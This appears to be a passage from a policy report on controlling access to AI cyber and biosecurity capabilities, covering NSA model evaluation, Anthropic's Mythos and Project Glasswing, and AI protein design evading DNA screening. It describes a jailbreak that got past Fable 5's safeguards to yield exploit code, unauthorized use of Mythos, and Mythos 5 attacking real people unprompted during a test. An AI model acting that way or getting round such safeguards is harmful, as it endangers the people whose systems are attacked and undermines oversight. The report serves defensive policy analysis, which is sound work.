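Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore judges the models and also wants to use them, and these roles could conflict. An agency that has found a model useful against a foreign network benefits if others get the model later and if the flaws it finds stay unrepaired. The 30-day limit and the bar on licensing restrict the NSA's ability to delay others' access, since it cannot use the framework to block a release, but they do not stop it from leaving flaws unrepaired.

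Kosiba said that people would double- and triple-check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. These checks are a useful safeguard for Americans' privacy, the main concern of the surveillance laws he was discussing, but they don't settle whether staff may use a model that a developer lent for defense on a foreign government's servers.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping offense and defense in one agency. People who break into networks know which defenses work, and defenders who can't talk to them would learn the same lessons more slowly. Britain also combines the two, since the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A developer could still let the two teams talk to each other but ask that they use separate accounts and separate copies of the model, with the defensive team's copy restricted to American systems and an inspector with clearance checking the logs.

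### The existing process for secret flaws

The US government already has a procedure for one part of this conflict, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, agencies use this process to choose whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. If the maker is told, it can repair the flaw for everyone. Keeping it secret lets the agency use it to get into foreign computers, but American hospitals and banks running the same software stay exposed.

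Under the charter the White House published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other departments involved, and each says whether it has an interest in the flaw. Intelligence agencies and the military take part, but so do civilian departments such as the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. They consider how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and what the government would gain by exploiting it. If they can't agree, a review board decides, by vote if necessary. The board also reconsiders flaws the government has kept secret.

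This works quite well for a single serious flaw. If the NSA used Mythos to find one in a common web server, the Treasury could argue that banks need it fixed more than the NSA needs to use it. The argument would be the same whether a person or a model found the flaw.

The number of flaws is a bigger problem. Breaking Defense reports that models such as Mythos can discover thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. If one campaign found 2,000 and the departments could properly consider 20 a week (both numbers are invented), they would need nearly two years to consider them all. AISI estimates that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Criminals might therefore find many of the same flaws before officials finished, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret.

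Officials could solve much of this by reversing the procedure. Every flaw found with a developer's model would go to the software's maker automatically, unless an agency asked for an exception within a few days, and the board would examine only the exceptions. The other flaws could go through the clearinghouse created by the June order, which is led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA and is meant to confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. But the order doesn't specify how the clearinghouse would work with the older process, or which gets a flaw first.

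Other findings from an attacker model fall outside the process. The charter excludes badly configured systems, so it wouldn't cover a hospital server with a shared password. More importantly, it covers flaws in products, not a model's general ability to attack. If the NSA learned that a new model could take over a certain kind of power company network in an afternoon, the charter wouldn't require it to consider telling power companies. The board would also have no say over whether the NSA could use that model abroad.

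Nondisclosure agreements are another gap. Under the charter, agreements with companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government discloses, and the June order calls for nondisclosure requirements on models that developers share. Those requirements are probably meant to protect the developers' trade secrets, but the terms should explicitly exclude flaws in other companies' software.

### A benchmark that outsiders can't check

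A developer that disagrees with AISI's results can read them, but it may not know which tasks its model attempted on the NSA's benchmark, what the model scored or how high the threshold was. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

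The NSA will probably make mistakes, judging by the errors in tests that outsiders could examine. Impossible tasks like those in ExploitGym could lead it to underestimate a dangerous model, and a configuration error like the one in AISI's Zero Energy range could make a weaker model look like a covered frontier model.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, check the benchmark, with the government still making the final decision. The centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Their review would probably catch technical errors. It would do less to address the conflict between offense and defense, because the centers work for the Pentagon and other agencies, and some already have close relationships with the agencies they would be checking. A team from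 the Department of Energy's laboratories would be somewhat further removed from those agencies.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. Without them, a small utility can't tell whether it could get a restricted model, and nobody can show that the government chose its partners for their needs rather than their connections.

Defenders also need to learn from the results. The nuclear tests showed that an agency can turn secret findings into indicators that people without clearance can use. The NSA could likewise announce that new models can now get past a certain type of protection, without describing the method. The NCSC publicly warned British organizations after the Zero Energy test, but an American hospital cannot know whether the classified benchmark's results warrant a similar warning.

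### The center stops publishing

For a time the civilian center offered a public alternative. On June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting it. On June 26, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published his letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the center "has been directed to cease the publication of its findings" from tests of frontier models. He asked them to let the center continue its work alongside the NSA's and to allow publication "to the extent possible."

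His argument was mostly about competition. He wrote that public results help American researchers and companies and warn customers away from unsafe Chinese models. Both evaluations he cites were of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing, so even before June outsiders could not count on seeing results for American models. An order to stop publishing would have deprived the public of less than it might seem, but it would also have ended the only regular source of official comparisons with Chinese models.

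Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios is known to have replied publicly. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the center was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News, and two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

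The center can still help publish methods. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October the center issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their limits during training or testing. It wrote them with the NSA and CISA, as Budd had urged it to do with such agencies. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and telling the government. Scale AI also published the chemistry test it had made with the center, along with scores for about 30 models. The incident practices, however, don't show how dangerous a particular model is.

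Critics quoted by ABC News worry that closer ties between the center and the White House could lead officials to soften or hide findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that closer ties could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. More money would help with staff and computing power, but it wouldn't by itself get the center's findings to the hospitals and software companies that could act on them.

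## Claude Mythos and access for vetted companies

A software company that can run a strong attacker model on its own code doesn't have to wait for the NSA's findings. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public, but let about 50 selected organizations use it to repair their own systems under a program called Project Glasswing. Within ten weeks, the program had grown to about 200 members, outsiders had used the model without permission, and a US government order had led Anthropic to switch off the model's successor.

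### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They used it through Anthropic's API or cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without receiving the weights.

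Anthropic therefore shared three of the four powers of custody. Each partner ran the model, chose which of its own systems to examine and saw the results. Anthropic expected partners to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing their source code, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks on a working system). Partners could also scan open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

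Anthropic covered much of the early use with up to $100 million in credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. It asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water, health care and communications companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying for access.

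Choosing members this way favors companies whose software many others rely on. If Mozilla repairs its Firefox browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including staff at hospitals outside Glasswing. But the update doesn't fix a hospital's own mistakes, such as a badly configured server. Few hospitals could claim that an attack on them would affect 100 million people.

### What the partners found

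Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 and fixed them all. Its earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth as many. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. In an update of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month.

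These are the partners' own counts, as Anthropic reported them, and the Firefox comparison is not a controlled experiment, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to judge because outsiders checked part of it. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the flaws with those ratings. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but that only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had claimed. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws:

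6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

The true number could be lower if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

To attack software, a hacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to do something the software's owner wouldn't allow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, although a working exploit helps prove that a flaw is real. A developer could therefore offer flaw-finding widely and limit exploit-writing to a smaller group, and Anthropic later moved in this direction. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation.

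Repairs went much more slowly than discovery. By May 22, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75 (14%). It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write fixes. The count was early, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. By that count, Anthropic knew of roughly 1,280 serious flaws that were apparently unrepaired, and anyone who stole the list would have little need for Mythos.

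### The April leak

Members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later, on April 21. The group collects information about unreleased AI models, and it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove it had access, according to The Next Web. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. The group used that access and information from an earlier data breach at the AI training company Mercor to work out where the model was, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

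The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group had the model build simple websites and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The group did not attack anyone. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains the harmless requests as a way to avoid Anthropic's attention. If so, the public's safety depended on the group's fear of losing its access.

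Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. It does not appear to have published a fuller account since, so outsiders don't know whether it had noticed the group before reporters called.

As far as anyone has reported, the weights never left Anthropic's control. The group didn't need them, because for two weeks its members could send requests to a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic could cut them off only once somebody noticed, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Monitoring for hacking requests would not have flagged people building websites, so Anthropic would have needed to check who was using the model as well as what they asked it to do.

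David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen." He said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner makes a leak more likely. If each organization independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented number), the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 40% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200.

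The argument is sound, but this leak is a poor example of it. The insider worked for Anthropic's own contractor, so a shorter list of partners wouldn't have kept the group out. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could break in, China must already have done so. That is possible, but nobody has published evidence of it.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that detect risky requests about hacking or biology and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Both versions use the same underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept ordinary customers from the hacking ability that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

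Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

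The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners. They had found a jailbreak, a prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Given this prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team brought this to the White House.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak exposed no unusual capability. Eight other models succeeded at the same exploit task when the company tested them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a downloadable Chinese model. If those tests were fair, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the public has seen little of the government's side. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's civilian testing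 center examined its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Even if the jailbreak had been serious, it would have been a weak reason to switch off Mythos 5. A jailbreak gets an ordinary user past safeguards, but Anthropic had deliberately given Glasswing partners a version with fewer safeguards. If the government objected to any foreigner having such a model, it should have said so before Anthropic gave it to partners abroad.

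### The protest and the return of access

On June 14, security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. SC Media reports that it soon had 126 signers, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and a former official in charge of responsible AI at the NSA. The letter argued that the jailbreak only let people review code for flaws, which defenders do every day, and that other available models could do the same. Its signers wanted any restrictions to rest on scientific evidence and a fair, transparent process.

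The letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at hacking but "not uniquely good." Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. He had a point, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little when one becomes unavailable. The letter is more convincing about the jailbreak than about Mythos. Korman also noted that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because Glasswing was so exclusive. Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, also opposed the order but accused some signers of playing down a danger they had earlier warned about.

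White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes, Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security problems.

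Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks, based on these questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
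- How many kinds of attack does it unlock?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. An agreed scale would make another sudden shutdown less likely, but only if the government commits to a score below which it won't act. It would be better if someone other than the developers did the scoring, since a developer has an interest in calling its own failures minor.

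The June order showed that when one company holds the weights, the government can stop every user within hours by writing to that company. This would be very useful if a model turned out to be dangerous. But defenders who had done nothing wrong lost the model just as quickly, and had no say in the decision.

### Allies left waiting

Foreign members had joined Project Glasswing only shortly before the shutdown. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the June 2 expansion included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A week later, Anthropic offered members an upgrade to Mythos 5. A European body that accepted on the first day could have used the new model for only three days before the shutdown. Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models, so members could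 presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

The end of the export controls did not restore access for all partners. On June 30, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over the remaining American and foreign members. The UK's AISI had Mythos 5 in time for its July test, but according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States, including AISI, had the newer Mythos 5.1 in September.

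Anthropic's rules of October 2026 move existing Glasswing members, on paper including foreign ones, to its highest access tier without a new approval for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants for that tier. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve armies, spies or police. These concerns are reasonable for a developer, but they mean that an ally's access depends on a foreign company's judgment and usually on a foreign government's as well.

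### The access rules since October

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't direct the model or ask it for an attack. Someone who borrowed a login to this product would therefore get much less than the Discord group did. However, a code scan can't test whether a hospital's staff would notice an intruder on the network, because that requires someone to be able to tell the model to attack.

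On October 6, Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program and added Mythos to it. The program had offered approved security professionals reduced safeguards on models weaker than Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules, and the table summarizes their tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
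| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part |

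Individuals have to show a government photo ID, and organizations have to provide their registration details. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also has to show evidence of its competence, such as CREST accreditation, which CBEST requires too. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

The two higher tiers require background checks, devices that the organization controls, company accounts and phishing-resistant logins, which would make a borrowed login harder to use. Both tiers also require controls on outbound network traffic. Mythos 5 attacked real people in AISI's test without anyone asking it to, and network controls are more likely to stop that than checks on whether the user is honest. Applicants attest to all these controls themselves, and the rules don't describe any inspection. The rules also apply to customers,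 whereas the April leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors.

To watch for misuse, Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days, and people review some of what its automatic monitors flag. Some organizations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it. A bank might reasonably want an exemption so that records of its tests stay off Anthropic's systems. But if an employee of that bank misused the model, Anthropic would have less evidence for detecting or investigating the misuse.

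Approved users still get some refusals. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and physical damage. Real criminals do these things to hospitals, but a test can stop once the testers are able to do the damage, as tests under CBEST do.

Most hospitals would qualify only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover attacking their own networks. A hospital without a red team would have to hire a testing firm that has Red Team Access and a separate approval for client work. The firm's staff would run the model and give the hospital a finished report. This resembles CBEST, except that the accreditor is a private company that sells the attacker model and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. A testing firm that lost access could apply again, but there is no mention of an independent appeal in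 the rules.

### OpenAI's approach

In June, OpenAI already had a formal vetting process, while Anthropic was still designing one for Mythos 5, Axios reports. OpenAI checked the identity and work of organizations and individual researchers. Those it approved could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, to hunt for bugs, study malware and reconstruct how attacks worked.

OpenAI became more restrictive as its models improved. In September, it gave only a small group the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. It planned to widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak. When Anthropic's Fable 5 refuses a request, it passes the request to a weaker model that may still help, and Anthropic tells the user. This is better for honest users than an outright refusal, but a security tester who relied on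 the weaker model's answers could underestimate what an attacker with Mythos would find.

Both companies sell access only to selected customers, which Axios observes lets them keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and also profit from those abilities. The two aims can conflict when a large customer wants access that its security doesn't justify. Selective access can also distort competition, because Glasswing's launch partners include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose rivals had to wait. In its launch announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects, but neither company has handed the choice of partners to one.

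### Is a head start worth the risk?

Policy researchers call this strategy differential access, which means giving defenders a dangerous ability earlier, or in a fuller form, than everyone else. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued for it in a 2025 report, and its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as an example.

The argument starts from the fact that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. An attacker needs only one that works and can use it immediately, while a defender has to find as many as possible, write fixes, check that they don't break anything and wait for users to install them. If both sides get a new model on the same day, attackers have the advantage for some time. A head start gives defenders time to fix flaws, and users time to install the fixes, before attackers find them.

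How much this access achieves depends on how quickly developers fix the flaws. Mozilla owns its code and can send updates directly to users, so it benefited greatly. The volunteers who had fixed 14% of the reported open-source flaws benefited much less, and more powerful models would have made their backlog longer. Money for maintainers might now do more good than access for another hundred companies. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for such work. But the credits pay only for the use of Claude, and experienced maintainers still have to spend time reviewing whatever it produces.

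The head start is also short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. If AISI was right in July that downloadable models were four to seven months behind in hacking, they matched Mythos Preview sometime between August and November. Anthropic's own products also caught up quickly. In a hacking test reported on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 has since moved ahead again, with 76.3%. The public can buy Opus 5.5, but only with its safeguards on.

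A short head start is still useful if defenders repair the most dangerous flaws first. But a short lead makes vetting more urgent, because a program that takes six months to admit a water company may give it a model that criminals already have. Two-day decisions for Defense Access are sensible if the checks can catch a criminal with a registered company.

The complaint that large firms come first is partly right. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced tools, and Glasswing reached about 200. Starting with makers of widely used software was reasonable because their repairs protect many others. But after the first few months, the greater need is among organizations whose weaknesses are specific to their own systems. Price also matters to them. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, about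 a third of the original rates.

Each additional user adds a risk of a leak, so wider access should come in the least risky form that meets the need. A water company can look for flaws in its code with a scanner that returns only results. To learn whether an attacker could reach its pumps, it can hire a vetted firm that runs the model from controlled machines. Very few organizations need their own unrestricted login. It would help if Anthropic and OpenAI published how many organizations they have approved and refused, and how often they have withdrawn access.

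## Testing DNA synthesis screening with protein design tools

Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos because it keeps the weights, but nobody can control who uses the AI tools that many biologists design proteins with, because anyone can download them. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft showed that such tools could disguise a toxin from the software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Although the tools were public, the researchers could still restrict access to their thousands of disguised sequences and their record of which ones the software had missed. They eventually gave this material to a small non-profit organization.

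### How DNA manufacturers check orders

A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids. Their order determines the shape the protein folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A biologist who has designed a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company such as Twist Bioscience. Some proteins are poisons and others help viruses infect people, so these companies check customers' orders.

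*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks that a DNA synthesis company makes on an order. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens, and the company looks more closely at any match. The company also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether their stated purpose is plausible. More than 40 companies and organizations coordinate these checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But Khan and Thorat (2026) point out in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* that the consortium can't enforce its standards and that companies often have no reliable way to verify what customers tell them.

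Screening software looks for resemblance to proteins already on a list. AI design tools can propose a protein with nearly the same shape as a listed toxin but a very different sequence of amino acids. The new protein might still be poisonous, and the software might not recognize it.

### What the study found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann first tried rewriting the poison ricin with protein design tools while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They sent the rewritten sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

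Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. It extended the test to 72 proteins, including 62 toxins and 10 proteins from viruses. The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants, about 1,000 per protein, and ran them through four screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

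Most random changes to a protein would ruin it, so a missed variant matters only if it still works. The team predicted each variant's shape and focused on those most likely to work. Before the fix, results varied by tool, and in some cases the software flagged barely any of these variants, Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast. After the fix, detection rose to 97%, according to Khan and Thorat.

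That still leaves 30 misses in every 1,000 variants. An attacker would have trouble exploiting them without knowing which variants get through and which of those work. A flagged order can also lead the company to question the customer. The record of what each tool missed is therefore among the study's most sensitive outputs.

The study tested the screening software but not the people who check customers. Khan and Thorat describe an experiment that came closer to testing both. With the FBI's knowledge, a team led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT placed real orders for disguised DNA sequences from ricin and the 1918 influenza virus, and most of the companies delivered them. The consortium replied that its system had worked as intended. Placing real orders tests more of the defense, but it also leads companies to ship the DNA.

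### Whether the fix still works

A predicted shape is weak evidence that a protein works, so *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* tested harmless proteins in the laboratory. The results suggest that the design tools were not yet good enough to rewrite a protein so that it still worked and got past the updated screening software. The original study may have overstated the immediate danger, but fixing the software before the design tools improved was still right.

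*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harder test of the four updated tools, which simulated an adversary who tried more than one way of avoiding detection. Two tools did well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

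The study also found a limit that updates are unlikely to remove. If design tools learn to produce working proteins with almost no resemblance to known ones, software that searches for resemblance will miss them. Screeners would then need software that predicts what a protein does, and none was ready for use. It is also unclear whether prediction would work on every kind of order. Wittmann and colleagues expect screeners to also need information about the customer and related orders.

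These results are encouraging, but they come largely from people who worked on the fix. Wittmann is an author of all three studies, and the two screening studies include authors from companies that develop screening software or sell DNA. Their participation made the fix possible, but a test by an outside group using its own variants would be more independent.

### Repairing the flaw before publishing it

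At the 2023 workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read the paper on ricin and advised Horvitz not to distribute it, according to The Tech. Horvitz's team also shared the finding with a few trusted contacts in government. One official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term for a software flaw that defenders don't know about yet.

The team then told the people who could fix the flaw before telling anyone else, as computer security researchers do. Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had a fix for the ricin variants within a week or two. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes 10 months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. Around July 2024, the team told the whole consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. In December 2024, the team released a preprint (a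 paper made public before peer review) with fewer details than the later *Science* article.

The repair went much faster than the open-source repairs under Project Glasswing, probably because a few suppliers could fix software that many DNA companies use. Companies outside the group didn't know about the flaw for months, which was acceptable because they couldn't have done much before a fix existed, and an early warning to everyone might have reached criminals. But the notice went through the consortium, so DNA companies that don't belong to it, or don't screen at all, benefited less.

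Deciding what to publish took far longer than fixing the flaw. Wittmann said the team wrote the first paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to two years on disclosure. Some advisers wanted to publish everything so that other people could build defenses, while others wanted to publish almost nothing. When the team submitted a cautious version to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the details it had left out. James Diggans of Twist, a co-author, told a National Academies workshop that the field needs more formal norms for deciding which information is too dangerous to share.

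### What the non-profit keeps

The team published the paper and let qualified researchers apply for the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, stores these materials and handles the applications. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, who co-authored the study, described three tiers on the Microsoft Research podcast.

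| Restricted material | How much the authors thought it might help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The rewritten protein sequences | A little, by saving the work of generating them |
| The sequences, with a record of whether the software flagged each one | Quite a bit |
| The complete code for the test | Potentially a lot, because the whole process would be ready to use |

In its written account, Microsoft also mentions low-risk summaries at the bottom of the scale. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and reason for wanting the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users then sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, including a promise not to disclose it.

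Alexanian said most people with a recognizable institution and a reason should get access, and someone without an institution can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it rejected them and invites them to reply if they disagree. This is more than Anthropic promises in its rules to a testing firm that loses access to Mythos, but the reply goes to IBBIS, so it isn't an independent appeal.

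IBBIS can lower the restrictions when the risks subside. Microsoft's account gives no date or test for this, which makes it easy to put off. A better rule would be to review each tier every year and release the old flagging records once DNA companies show they no longer use the vulnerable software. The code might need to stay restricted longer, since someone could use it with newer design tools.

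There appears to be no public count of how many people have applied, been accepted or been refused, so it is hard to judge whether the committee is too strict or too lenient. Wittmann and colleagues also used the arrangement for the sensitive data from their July 2026 study, which they placed with IBBIS.

### Is a small non-profit a good guard?

IBBIS controls who sees the results of this group's tests, but it has none of the other three powers that make up custody. Anyone can already keep and run the design tools, and IBBIS has no say over what people design with them.

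An obvious criticism of the restrictions is that a skilled team could repeat the work with public tools, since Horvitz and Wittmann needed only a few weeks for their first version. Alexanian answers that the authors considered whether publishing each item would add to the existing danger. They published the items that wouldn't and restricted the rest because those might make an attack easier. They didn't claim that the restrictions would make an attack impossible.

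This reply is convincing for the flagging records, because someone who repeated the design work would still not know which sequences commercial screening software had flagged. It is weaker for the sequences, because a capable group could design its own. Restricting them mainly stops people who lack the skill to run the tools, most of whom would also struggle to make a working toxin. But the restriction is only a small burden on honest researchers if IBBIS answers applications quickly.

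A small organization may also struggle to stop a determined thief. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and sharing the material in perpetuity, and the plan is for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS closes. These measures address the risk that IBBIS runs out of money, but not the risk of theft. Neither Microsoft's account nor the podcast explains how IBBIS secures the files or who checks that it does.

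Sharing creates a similar problem because IBBIS can't take back a file once an approved researcher has a copy, whereas Anthropic can close a user's account. A nondisclosure agreement would let IBBIS sue after a leak, but the material may already be public by then. IBBIS could keep more control by running the tests itself. A software company would submit its screening tool, and IBBIS would return the detection rate with enough explanation for the company to fix what the tool missed, much as NNSA checked Anthropic's nuclear classifier without handing over NNSA's secrets. Researchers who needed the sequences themselves could still apply for them.

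IBBIS is independent of the design tools' developers in that it doesn't sell their products. It is less independent of this study, because Microsoft funded the arrangement and IBBIS's technical lead helped write the paper. IBBIS also offers its own free screening software, the Common Mechanism, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *safeguarding gene synthesis*, so another software maker might object if IBBIS refused it data that could improve its competing tool. The endowment helps protect IBBIS's independence, because IBBIS doesn't have to ask Microsoft for more money every year. Publishing the committee's members and its refusal rate would also help.

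Even with these weaknesses, a non-profit is a reasonable choice for this material. If Microsoft had kept it, a company that develops AI would have decided which outside scientists could check its work. A national security agency could have guarded it better, but researchers in other countries might not have had access. IBBIS would be a much weaker choice if it had to hold a powerful attacker model, which would be more valuable to a thief and would need expensive computers to run.

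### Controlling the design tools as well

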